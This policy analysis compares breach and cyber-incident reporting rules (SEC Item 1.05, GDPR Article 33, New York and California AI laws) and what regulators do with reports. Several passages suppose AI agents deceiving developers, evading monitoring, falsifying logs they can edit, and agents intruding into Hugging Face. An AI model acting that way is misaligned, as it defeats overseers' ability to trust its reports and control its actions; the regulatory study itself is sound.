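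Many companies classified incidents quickly, even though the trigger, like "determining" in New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, leaves them free to do it slowly. According to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, the median company filed 4.5 business days after it detected the incident, and nearly half filed within four. Morrison's *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of 75 filings, with 32% made within four days of discovery and another 46% between the fifth and eighth days.

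Gibson Dunn, another law firm, found that most of the first 17 companies to use Item 1.05 reported no material effect on their operations and generally expected none on their overall finances, or had not yet decided. Greenberg Traurig (2025) suggests that companies may have used the item anyway because they feared being second-guessed. A company that files at once under the mandatory item is hard to accuse of hiding an incident or taking too long to classify it.

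These figures do not prove that a determination trigger is harmless. They include only companies that filed, so a company that spent two months deciding that an incident was immaterial would not appear. Debevoise also found that 65% of the companies had disclosed an operational disruption. Customers notice when a company's systems stop working, so many of these companies probably could not have kept the incident quiet for long.

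The SEC's staff objected to the unnecessary filings. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, a statement of 21 May 2024, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had determined to be material. They could disclose other incidents under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements. Gerding, who directed the SEC division that reviews company filings, worried that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones, or serious ones for minor. The statement had no legal force, but companies changed what they did almost immediately, as Debevoise's counts show:

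| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that gave a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Companies disclosed incidents at about the same pace as before, roughly five a month, but now reported most of them under the voluntary item. The mandatory item became more informative, since over half of the companies using it described a material impact, compared with about an eighth before. The numbers are small, and some companies may have changed their practice because SEC staff wrote to them directly, sending 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings between May and July 2024.

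One of those letters went to AT&T, which had disclosed that hackers stole call and text records for nearly all its customers. AT&T had not determined whether the theft would materially affect its finances, and the staff asked why it had used Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impact to describe, but the staff disagreed. A theft this large would clearly have to be reported to a privacy regulator, but the SEC's rule exists to inform investors, so the same theft could belong under the voluntary heading.

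Since then companies have used Item 1.05 even less. In Debevoise's updated count from May 2026, as reported by Compliance Hub (2026), 29 companies had used Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01. If Debevoise counted in the same way both times, only three more companies used the mandatory item in almost 17 months. Most of the incidents that companies first disclosed voluntarily were never found to be material, perhaps because few of them were. But a company that can satisfy the public with a voluntary notice also has less reason to reach the uncomfortable conclusion that an incident is material, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

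Industry groups want the SEC to abolish the item. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, complained in a petition that companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones. In April 2026 SIFMA and four banking associations asked again, according to Free Writings. They argued that public notices distract staff from an ongoing attack, alert the attackers and expose companies to lawsuits over incomplete early statements. Failing that, they wanted the item to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm".

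Thomson Reuters reported that the SEC planned to propose wider changes to its disclosure rules in autumn 2026. The proposal it issued on 13 November concerns executive and director pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Item 1.05 therefore appears to remain in force in December 2026, with no published proposal to rescind it. Most of the associations' complaints are about publicity, so they would be weak objections to a confidential report to a state office.

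### Incidents that authorities never hear about

Nobody can count the reportable incidents that companies don't report, but comparing reporting rates between countries gives some indication of how many there are. Leiden University's *Bart Custers on notification obligation data leaks* (2020) puts Dutch reports in 2019 at 27,000, or about 156 per 100,000 people. If two thirds of the ICO's 500 weekly calls in 2018 led to reports, Britain was producing about 17,000 a year, or 26 per 100,000. The Dutch rate was six times as high, although both countries were in the European Union and applied the same Article 33 of the GDPR.

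This comparison is rough because the British estimate comes from the first few months of the GDPR and leaves out organisations that reported without calling. Dutch organisations had also been under a national reporting duty since 2016. Even so, Dutch organisations are unlikely to lose control of personal data six times as often as British ones, so some of the gap must come from how organisations in each country interpret the reporting threshold or whether they obey the rule.

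The gap does not show which country was closer to the right number. Custers, a law professor at Leiden, argued that the large increase in Dutch reports meant the duty was failing, since its purpose was to make organisations improve their security. But reports also rise when more organisations comply, or when the threshold falls, as it did in the Netherlands when the GDPR replaced a national rule that covered only serious leaks. Nieuwesteeg and Faure cite a 2017 Dutch newspaper article that reported many companies were ignoring the duty. A country can get too many reports of misdirected emails and still get too few of serious intrusions.

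Their estimate of the cost of catching companies that don't report breaches explains why q is usually low. Suppose the Dutch authority wanted a 10% chance of detecting an unreported breach, and an audit would find half of those it looked for. It would have to audit 20% of the country's 132,000 organisations every year. If one employee can do 20 audits a year, this would take 1,320 people and cost about €132 million. In 2017 the whole authority had the equivalent of 72.5 full-time staff.

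If a quarter of those staff did nothing but audits, they could reach about 0.27% of organisations a year. Nieuwesteeg and Faure give this as the chance of detection, but they also assume that an audit finds only half of breaches, which would make the chance about 0.14%. With a €10 million fine, the expected penalty for hiding a breach that is certainly reportable would then be about €14,000, which would not persuade a company to report if reporting would cost it €50,000.

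In practice, q depends much more on customers, journalists, security researchers and employees. Companies also report when they have no reason to under the formula. Nieuwesteeg and Faure found that Dutch and American organisations were reporting breaches even though there was little enforcement, and suggest that some do so because they think it is right to obey the law.

A company can also report on time but leave out most of the incident. Sentara Hospitals, an American hospital group, misread HIPAA's rule on what counts as a breach, and so gave the government too low a count of the people affected. Suppose a hospital posts 500 bills to the wrong addresses, and ten of them mention a diagnosis. If its staff believe that only medical details count, they will report ten people. The formula does not help here, because the staff would set p at zero for the other 490 whatever the penalty.

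Debevoise describes a less innocent example, involving the American bank Flagstar. After a cyberattack in January 2021, the bank announced that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". The SEC alleged that the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account balances. The bank settled in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

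The SEC also examined how Flagstar had classified the incident. The people responsible for disclosure received regular updates, but the bank's procedures did not set out what makes an incident material, which of these people should decide, or how to record the decision. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety team sent every alert to the lawyers but nobody had the job of comparing the alerts with the legal definition.

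### The European proposal for a higher threshold

The European Commission now wants to reduce the number of breach reports. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it proposed on 19 November 2025, is separate from the AI Omnibus that came into force in July 2026. It would make two main changes to Article 33:

| | Current Article 33 | Digital Omnibus proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When a controller must notify the authority | Unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk | If the breach is likely to result in a high risk |
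| Time limit | 72 hours after becoming aware | 96 hours after becoming aware |

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* adds that controllers across the EU would use a common reporting template. The Commission argues that the changes would simplify the rules and focus reporting on the more serious incidents. The ICO's experience partly supports this, since many organisations found it hard to decide whether a minor breach carried enough risk to report.

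The extra day is the less important change. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed it but expected it to make "very little difference" to most companies. A first report would still be brief, because companies need much longer than 96 hours to gather the details, which the GDPR already lets them send later.

The higher threshold could eliminate many reports. Suppose a breach has a 30% chance of being reportable under the current rule but a 3% chance under the new one. With a $10 million penalty and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty for not reporting falls from $300,000 to $30,000, so a company that would spend $50,000 on reporting stops reporting. Also, a controller that cannot tell how risky a breach is should report it today, but under the proposal that uncertainty could justify not reporting it.

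Nieuwesteeg and Faure's analysis predates the proposal but offers a strong argument against this change. They wanted a high threshold for telling the people affected and a low one for telling the authority. Thousands of letters about minor breaches take up people's time and make them likely to ignore the next letter, whereas a report to an authority avoids both problems and costs little to process. An authority is also usually a better judge of risk than a company, because it sees many breaches and most companies see few. Under Article 34, it can order a company to warn people when the company has wrongly decided not to, but only if it knows about the breach.

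They may underestimate the burden on authorities, some of which struggled with the number of reports after 2018. Still, an authority can deal with minor reports quickly but has no way to recover information it never received.

The proposal is not yet law. Council of the EU (2026) records a revised compromise text for national governments to discuss on 27 May. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes the proposal as awaiting a committee decision in the Parliament, with the latest committee amendments dated 27 July 2026. The Council and the Parliament must agree on a text before it can take effect, so controllers should keep following the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold.

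### Thresholds in the AI laws

The American AI laws already have a much higher threshold than the one the Commission proposes, because most kinds of critical safety incident count only once harm has occurred. This is close to the "actual harm" test that the banking associations want from the SEC. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a different list, so the two can disagree about the same incident:

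| Incident | State AI laws | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days |
| An unsupervised agent does $20 million of damage to property and hurts nobody | Reportable only on the broader reading of "catastrophic risk" | Reportable within 15 days if the harm is serious |
| A model deceives its developer during ordinary work and does no harm | Reportable if the manner of it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not on the list, unless the model also causes a serious cybersecurity breach |
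| An out-of-control model slightly injures one person | Reportable | Probably not reportable, because the harm to health must be serious |

The code has the lower threshold for reporting theft and property damage, while the state laws have the lower one for deception. A developer that follows both lists will report more than either one requires alone, but some worrying incidents will still fall outside both.

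A high threshold leaves incidents unreported in two ways. First, the law may not require a report, in which case p is zero and no penalty can make a difference. The theft of weights in the table is one example, and OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face seems to be another. Second, the incident may well be reportable, but the developer decides that reporting it is not worthwhile.

The state penalties are small enough to allow many cases of the second kind. With a maximum of $1 million and a reporting cost of $50,000, a report pays only if p × q is above 5%. For a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, where the maximum is $3 million, the threshold is 1.7%. For a company with $10 billion in turnover facing the GDPR's 2% maximum, it is 0.025%. This comparison makes the GDPR look stronger than it is, because authorities rarely impose the maximum. At the $500,000 that Twitter paid,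 the threshold is 10%.

If a model deceives its developer inside the lab, q may be very low and p may be open to dispute. Reporting could also cost far more than $50,000. In the earlier example of a developer planning a share sale, the risk of a leak alone accounted for about $17 million of the cost.

A lab has other reasons to report. Its employees may tell the state about an incident themselves, and a lab that hid a dangerous failure could lose customers or face stricter laws. Some labs may also want a reputation for openness, which was one of the ICO's explanations for over-reporting. These reasons could lead a lab to report generously, but a state cannot count on every lab to weigh them the same way.

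Over-reporting would be a smaller problem for AI than for personal data, because only a few companies train frontier models. If ten developers each sent 20 doubtful reports a year, the total would be 200, about what the ICO's breach line received in two working days in 2018. An AI report may take far longer to assess, and a developer that forwarded every alert from its automated monitors could still overwhelm a small office. But the state could ask that developer to stop, which is harder with 132,000 organisations.

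The small number of companies also weakens Nieuwesteeg and Faure's objection to audits. Even if auditing an AI developer took one official a full year instead of ten days, ten officials could audit ten developers annually. A state could therefore raise q considerably at modest cost, if developers kept the records an auditor would need.

Without audits, a state will struggle to recognise under-reporting. The gap between Dutch and British breach reports is visible because both countries produced thousands of them. If a developer has an average of one reportable incident every two years, and incidents are independent, it has about a 61% chance of having none in a given year. A year without a report is then the most likely result for an honest developer, and it looks the same as a year in which a developer hid an incident.

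## What regulators have done with the reports

Requiring developers to report incidents achieves little if nobody acts on the reports. European data protection authorities have more experience with incident reports than almost anyone else. The Dutch authority alone received 39,407 breach reports in 2025, or nearly 160 every working day.

### How an authority handles a report

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico’s rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), the Dutch authority's review of the year's breaches, describes how its inspectors deal with a report:

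1. The organisation files the report. Since 2024, more organisations have been able to combine several breaches in one "bulk report", which they mostly use for letters sent to the wrong person.
2. An inspector judges how dangerous the breach is. The inspector looks at how well the organisation had thought about security beforehand, and whether it is now limiting the damage and warning victims who face a high risk.
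3. The inspector may telephone the organisation to ask questions and give binding advice.
4. The inspector can investigate further, sometimes by examining computer systems on site. The authority can also demand extra security measures.
5. In serious cases the authority imposes a fine. It mentions one for 2025, against HAN, a university of applied sciences.
6. Inspectors compare reports to find trends, and then advise organisations or warn a whole sector.

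One inspector's account shows how a phone call and a few questions can lead to more victims being informed. An IT company reported a ransomware attack that had locked its own systems and those of some customers. The inspector called and asked for the forensic investigators' findings and a copy of the message the company had sent to customers. These showed that the company had misjudged the size of the theft. The attackers had taken a lot of data, but the company had too few logs to tell which, so it had relied on the attackers' own claims. Some customers had wrongly concluded that their employees' and clients' data was safe. The inspector told the company to correct its message, and more organisations and victims then learned of the theft.

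A shorter deadline would not have corrected that mistake, because the company believed its own report. The inspector found the mistake by asking for the evidence behind the report. In the United States, lawyers often tell forensic investigators not to write down their findings, so the inspector might have had no document to request.

### What four authorities receive

Britain kept the GDPR's rule on breach reports after leaving the European Union, so its figures are comparable with those of the three EU countries in the table. The report totals come from the British ICO's *Performance overview*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Dutch review and the French CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

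| | Britain, 2025/26 | Ireland, 2025 | Netherlands, 2025 | France, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach reports | 17,431 | 6,521 | 39,407 | 6,167 |
| Change from the year before | +40% | −16% | +4% | +9.5% |
| Reports per 100,000 people | 25 | 120 | 218 | 9 |
| Formal outcomes | 2% of reports went to formal investigation | Fines in two cases that began with breach reports | One fine after a breach investigation | 23 sanctions that involved poor security, whatever prompted them |

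The Dutch rate is about 24 times the French one, mainly because Dutch organisations report far more small mistakes. Misdirected letters made up 64% of Dutch reports and cyberattacks only 6%, whereas hacking caused half of the French ones, according to GRC Report's *France’s Privacy Watchdog Says the Situation Is “Very Worrying”*. Per head, Dutch organisations reported about three times as many cyberattacks as French ones, but about 45 times as many other breaches. The two countries may define a cyberattack differently, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. In Ireland, too, half of the reports concerned correspondence sent to the wrong recipient, and the DPC judged that 55% of reported breaches carried low or no identifiable risk.

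Annual totals of breach reports are a poor measure of how dangerous a year was. Dutch reports rose from 25,694 in 2023 to 37,839 in 2024, partly because of bulk reporting and partly because a single attack on AddComm, a company that handles customer mailings, led to 5,407 reports. The totals are also uncertain, as the Dutch data protection authority first put the 2025 figure at 44,374 and later corrected it to 39,407.

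An authority that can sort small reports quickly need not spend much time on them. Suppose an inspector spends ten minutes on each of the 25,189 misdirected letters that Dutch organisations reported, and a full day on each of the 2,428 cyberattacks. If one person works 1,500 hours a year, the letters would occupy about three people and the cyberattacks about twelve.

But the same authorities have much other work. The CNIL has 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million, and the Irish commission has 295 staff, according to McGinley, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*. Complaints from the public rose by 45% in Ireland in 2025, and many complainants had used AI tools to write their letters. In Britain complaints rose by 81% in a year, to 76,743. The CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, writes that new European laws have greatly increased its workload while its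 staff and equipment have not grown to match. In a set of recommendations, the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has asked politicians to make it possible to do more preventive supervision aimed at the greatest risks.

### How many reports lead to an investigation

In Britain, the ICO closed 91% of the 2025/26 reports after informal action such as advice, closed 7% with no further action, and investigated the remaining 2%, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, had already criticised the previous year's fall in the share of reports investigated, from 6% to 3%, as part of a trend away from adequate enforcement. The ICO responds that the number of investigations and fines is the wrong measure, because it aims to change how organisations behave before anyone suffers harm.

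The ICO can reasonably investigate a low percentage of reports if most are about misdirected letters. It is more worrying that the number of investigations seems not to have risen with the number of reports. The ICO investigated 3% of the 12,412 reports in 2024/25, or about 370, and 2% of the 17,431 reports a year later, or about 350. These counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but they suggest that the number of investigations depends on how many staff the ICO has rather than on how many serious breaches there are.

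The ICO's defence is hard to test because "informal action" could mean a call like the Dutch inspector's or a standard email. "Investigation" is also imprecise. HNK Solicitors, a law firm that represents breach victims, counts 43 investigations under the UK GDPR in 2024/25, while the 3% implies about 370, so the two figures must measure different things.

Large fines don't show how regulators handle breach reports. Two cases about cookies accounted for most of the €487 million in fines that the CNIL issued in 2025, according to *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026) from the law blog Data Protection Report. Almost all of Ireland's fines that year came from a single case about TikTok's transfers of data to China.

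The Irish commission closes most files fairly quickly. By the end of December, it had finished assessing 85% of the year's reports. But a formal inquiry can take years. The University of Limerick reported 12 breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, and the commission issued its decision on them in December 2025, almost six years after the last report.

In another case, the City of Dublin Education and Training Board reported malware on a web server that held the data of about 13,000 student grant applicants. The commission asked the board to tell the applicants. The board refused until December 2020, more than two years after it had learned of the breach. The commission issued its decision in June 2025.

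Receiving a report 12 days earlier makes no practical difference to a decision that takes six years. A short deadline is useful mainly in the first days, when an official can still get a warning sent or a leak closed. An authority that cannot act in those days gains little from a 72-hour deadline compared with a 15-day one.

### Investigating every large breach

The Office for Civil Rights at the US health department enforces HIPAA. It opens an inquiry into every reported breach that affects 500 or more people and lists the breach on a public website. Hospitals know to expect questions after they report a large breach, and patients and researchers can look it up.

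The drawback is that the number of people affected determines how investigators spend much of their time. The office investigates the theft of a laptop with 600 names and addresses but may not investigate a leak of 50 psychiatric files. Inquiries also increase in any year with more successful hacks, even if the office has no more staff, so a backlog is a constant risk.

A state could copy the rule for AI incidents without that drawback, since it may receive only a handful of reports a year and could look into all of them. It would not need a threshold based on the number of victims, and such a threshold would exclude incidents in which a model deceived its developer but hurt nobody.

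### What made the reports useful

Reports have been most useful when an authority looked at many of them together, because it could see that several breaches had the same cause, while each organisation could see only its own. In France, incidents at eight processors led to 10% of the 2025 notifications, or about 600, according to a CNIL (2026) brochure on cybersecurity. An authority that knows this can deal with the eight processors instead of writing to hundreds of their customers.

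The CNIL has also used breach reports to decide what to inspect. By 2024 it had noticed that attackers kept exploiting the same weaknesses, including stolen passwords and a failure to detect intrusions. In spring 2025 it urged organisations with large databases to require anyone logging in remotely to give a second proof of identity besides the password. It gave them time to adapt and planned checks throughout 2026. According to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, half of the CNIL's inspections and enforcement for the year would concern data security. Breach reports still rose in 2025, but attacks may have increased as well, so the rise does not show that the advice failed.

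The Dutch authority also issued narrower warnings. After attacks on hotels, booking platforms and airlines, it advised tourism companies not to keep all their customer data in one place and to monitor their systems for intruders. It also explained to public bodies why drawing a digital black bar over a name does not remove the name from a document. The authority did not need to investigate a particular company to give either warning, but it did need enough reports to see that each mistake was common.

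Authorities have also found ways to look for reports that never arrived:

- The Dutch authority received 1,376 tips about breaches in 2025. Inspectors use these, along with news stories, to check whether the organisation concerned has filed a report and properly informed the victims.
- A document published by Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, notes that the tax authority files few breach reports for an organisation of its size. The data protection authority held talks with tax officials in late 2024 about how they handle breaches, and wrote to them about it the next year in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Proces afhandeling van gemelde datalekken door Belastingdienst* (2025).
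- The Irish commission could not tell whether its 16% fall in reports meant better security or more organisations deciding that their breaches were below the threshold. It has begun checking the internal breach records that the GDPR obliges organisations to keep.

An AI office could use tips in the same way. Comparing report counts will work less well because there are so few developers. Checking developers' internal records would be the best substitute, but the state AI laws do not expressly require developers to keep them.

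### California's receiving office

In California, developers and members of the public send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The reports go through a confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

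The summaries could help an official judge an incident report. If a developer reports in June that a model evaded its monitoring, the official can check what the developer said in April about how likely that was. If the developer had called it very unlikely, the official would have good reason to ask questions, as the Dutch inspector did.

But SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to answer such questions. Under the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

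California's Governor Newsom has since signed two bills on outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both laws are about assessing AI systems, so they may not help an official find out whether a developer reported an incident on time.

Nobody outside the government can yet judge how Cal OES handles reports. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far. There is therefore no official count yet of the incidents reported in the law's first year. The summary will cover incidents that the office has reviewed, so it will omit tips from the public that nobody reviews.

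The year's best-known incident, the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, may not be in it either, because California said the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

California may soon ask for more reports and be able to do more with them. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The length of the deadline would matter much more if the state gained this shutdown power. At present, an official who hears of a dangerous model on day 3 can do little more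 than one who hears on day 15, but with that power could stop the model 12 days sooner.

### New York's receiving office

New York is creating its office within the Department of Financial Services, which has received cybersecurity reports from banks and insurers under a 72-hour rule since 2017. The department is used to getting short, incomplete notices and asking for more. It also licenses those firms and sends examiners into them, so incident reports are only one of its sources. It does not license AI developers, and the large ones only have to file a disclosure statement and keep it up to date. The new office will therefore depend more on what developers choose to put in their reports.

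The office can address this through its power to make rules, which, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, extends to requiring "post-critical safety incident information". It could require developers to answer questions after a report, or to provide the logs and test results on which the report relies. That would give New York something close to the Dutch inspector's most effective tool.

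The office may also share reports with other government agencies, including the Attorney General, who can seek penalties for a failure to report. The office itself can impose penalties only for missing or false disclosure statements, up to $1,000 a day. It can recommend changes to the law in its annual report to the governor and legislature. For example, it could propose a clearer definition if many developers ask whether the same kind of incident counts.

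### Deciding which AI incidents come first

The most detailed guidance on implementing SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also argues that the state will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, now works at Cal OES and can bring its advice there.

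Singer and colleagues see SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Regulators with that purpose need to rank reports differently than European authorities do. A Dutch inspector ranks a report mainly by the danger to the people whose data has leaked, so a breach that hurt nobody gets the lowest priority. For an AI office, a report of a model that deceived its developer without doing any harm may be the most valuable of the year, because it is an early warning.

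An AI office could sort reports first by whether the danger is continuing and then by whether the same failure could happen at another developer. A continuing danger warrants a telephone call the same day. The office also has reason to study a report closely when the failure could happen elsewhere, even if the original developer has fixed the problem.

Answering the second question takes staff who understand how the models work. Even the CNIL, with 303 employees, has only six people in its AI unit, and its president says the unit needs more. An AI office may need several people who can read an agent's logs and argue with the developer's engineers about how to interpret them, though it will not need dozens to sort reports of misdirected letters.

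The small number of AI incident reports will also make it hard to publish anything useful about them. Ireland can state, without identifying anyone, that half of its 6,521 breach reports involved information sent to the wrong recipient. If California receives two reports in a year, an anonymised and aggregated summary might reveal only that two incidents took place, because any further detail could identify the developer.

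Both states could reduce this problem by publishing warnings about how AI systems fail instead of accounts of incidents. Suppose an agent hides its actions by writing false entries in a log that it has permission to edit. Other developers need to know that such logs are unsafe, but not whose agent did it or when. The office could send that warning within days instead of waiting for the annual summary.

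## Penalties for reporting late or hiding an incident

Data breach authorities usually do not penalize late reporting. When they do, they seek far smaller penalties than they have sought from companies that hid a breach.

### Late reports

The table shows four cases in which lateness was all or part of the charge. Days are counted from the company's discovery of the breach, except for Delta Dental, where they are counted from its first evidence that attackers had taken files.

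| Company | Authority | Days to report | Limit | Penalty | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Health | US Office for Civil Rights, 2017 | 101 | 60 days | $475,000 | Late notice to patients and the media |
| Booking.com | Dutch data protection authority, 2020 | 25 | 72 hours | €475,000 | None |
| Healthplex | New York DFS, 2025 | 135 | 72 hours | $2 million | Email retention, login security, false certification |
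| Delta Dental | New York DFS, 2026 | 162 | 72 hours | $2.25 million | Data retention, incident response planning |

The Booking.com breach began in December 2018, when telephone fraudsters persuaded staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates to reveal their logins for a Booking.com system. The fraudsters obtained the booking details of 4,109 people and the credit card details of 283, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*. Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 but did not tell the Dutch authority until 7 February, 22 days after the 72-hour deadline. It had warned the customers on 4 February and offered to compensate them for any losses.

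The company stressed to SecurityWeek that the fine was for reporting late, not for its security. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-president, accepted that a breach can happen to a company that takes good precautions, but called the failure to report it in time a "serious violation", according to GRC World Forums.

Hodge points out in *Booking.com fined $557K under GDPR for reporting data breach late* that the fine was slightly larger than the €450,000 Twitter paid in Ireland. But Twitter was only about two days late, so it paid roughly €225,000 per day of delay, compared with about €22,000 for Booking.com, though part of Twitter's fine was for poor records. If fines barely grow with the delay, a company that has just missed its deadline has little financial reason to file tomorrow instead of next month.

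Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, lost paper schedules from its operating rooms. It told the regulator after 101 days and the patients after 104, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time Waits for No One* (2017). HHS, the US health department, described the settlement that followed as the first under HIPAA over late reporting. The law firm McDonald Hopkins notes that the regulator counted each late day as a separate violation, which at least in principle gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to report soon.

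In each of the two New York cases, the Department of Financial Services (DFS) settled several charges for a single sum, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for lateness. Healthplex, an insurance agent and claims adjuster, learned on 24 November 2021 that an intruder was using an employee's email account, which held over 100,000 messages. It told DFS in April 2022. According to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS fines licensee $2 million for lack of email retention policy* (2025), DFS also penalised Healthplex for having no policy for deleting old email, for not requiring a second proof of identity at login, and for certifying that it complied with the rules when it did not.

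The DFS clock starts when a company "determines" that an incident has occurred, and the Delta Dental case bears on how long a company can wait before making that determination. According to WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026), the insurer found hostile code on its file transfer servers on 1 June 2023, and on 6 July it found evidence that attackers had taken files. Its forensic review ended on 27 November, and it told DFS on 15 December. WilmerHale concludes that DFS expects notice while the forensic work is still going on.

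That is probably right, but the case does not prove it. Delta Dental waited 18 days after the review ended, so it was late on any reading of the rule. It also settled, so no court considered when the 72 hours began. A developer whose experts still disagreed about whether a model's conduct had increased catastrophic risk would have a better argument for waiting than Delta Dental, which knew its files had been taken.

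DFS blamed the delay largely on Delta Dental's incident response plan, which did not properly explain the company's reporting duties. The settlement bars Delta Dental from claiming the penalty on its insurance or deducting it from its taxes.

### Hidden incidents

Uber was already under investigation when it hid its 2016 breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was examining the company's security after a hacker stole drivers' data in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, whom Uber hired as chief security officer in 2015, testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that Uber had been hacked again through the same weakness, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. The hackers had taken records on about 57 million passengers and drivers.

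Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, and in return they signed a non-disclosure agreement in which they falsely stated that they had not taken any data. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan also told him that no data had been taken. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November, about a year after Uber had learned of it.

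Uber paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and Washington, D.C. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018), the states alleged that top executives had directed a cover-up when the law required a prompt report. The settlement also required Uber to set up a way for employees to raise ethical concerns and to have an outside expert regularly assess its security.

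A jury convicted Sullivan of two felonies in October 2022, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld both convictions in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

One conviction was for obstructing the FTC's investigation. Sullivan argued that the jury should have been required to decide whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The appeals court found it unnecessary to settle that point because Uber had such a duty, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty without owing that duty personally. The other conviction was for misprision of a felony, which means concealing a felony one knows has been committed. Sullivan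 claimed that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access, but the court held that Uber could not make the hack lawful afterwards.

Neither crime consists of missing a notification deadline, so the case is less of a warning to AI developers than it may appear. The obstruction statute protects proceedings before federal agencies, but AI incident reports go to state offices. Misprision requires a felony, and a model that deceives its developer cannot commit one because it is not a person. A security chief who covered up a theft of model weights by human hackers would be much closer to Sullivan's position.

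Yahoo's silence looks more like neglect than a cover-up. Within days of an intrusion in December 2014, its security team knew that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Senior managers and lawyers heard about it, but according to the SEC (2018), the company did not properly investigate the breach or adequately consider whether to tell investors. It did not consult its auditors or outside lawyers, and in its financial filings it kept describing breaches as something that might happen. Yahoo disclosed the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon.

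Altaba, the company left after Yahoo sold its main business, paid $35 million without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first public company the SEC had charged with failing to disclose a breach adequately, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Yahoo's Successor Settles First-Ever Case Involving SEC Charges* (2018). An SEC official said the agency did not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure, but considered Yahoo's response too poor to qualify. The SEC's approach gives some protection against the weakness of a determination trigger, because a regulator can act against a company that never makes the determination.

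### How often authorities punish lateness

European authorities received an average of 443 breach reports a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 161,700 in total, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another law firm, CMS (2026), added 440 fines to its database of GDPR fines in the year to March 2026. These were for all kinds of violations, many unrelated to breaches. Even if all 440 had been for late reports, authorities would have fined only about one report in 370.

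Most reports presumably arrive on time, so the chance that a late one leads to a fine is higher. If one report in ten is late, that chance is at most 2.7%, which assumes that every fine concerns lateness. If only one fine in twenty does, which seems more realistic, the chance is 0.14%, or roughly one in 700. The shares of late reports and of fines for lateness are both guesses. The estimate also compares fines and reports from the same period, but Delta Dental settled more than two years after its report and Healthplex more than three. Some authorities also don't publish all their fines. Even so, fines for late reports are probably rare. The Booking.com fine was only the Dutch authority's eighth under the GDPR for any reason.

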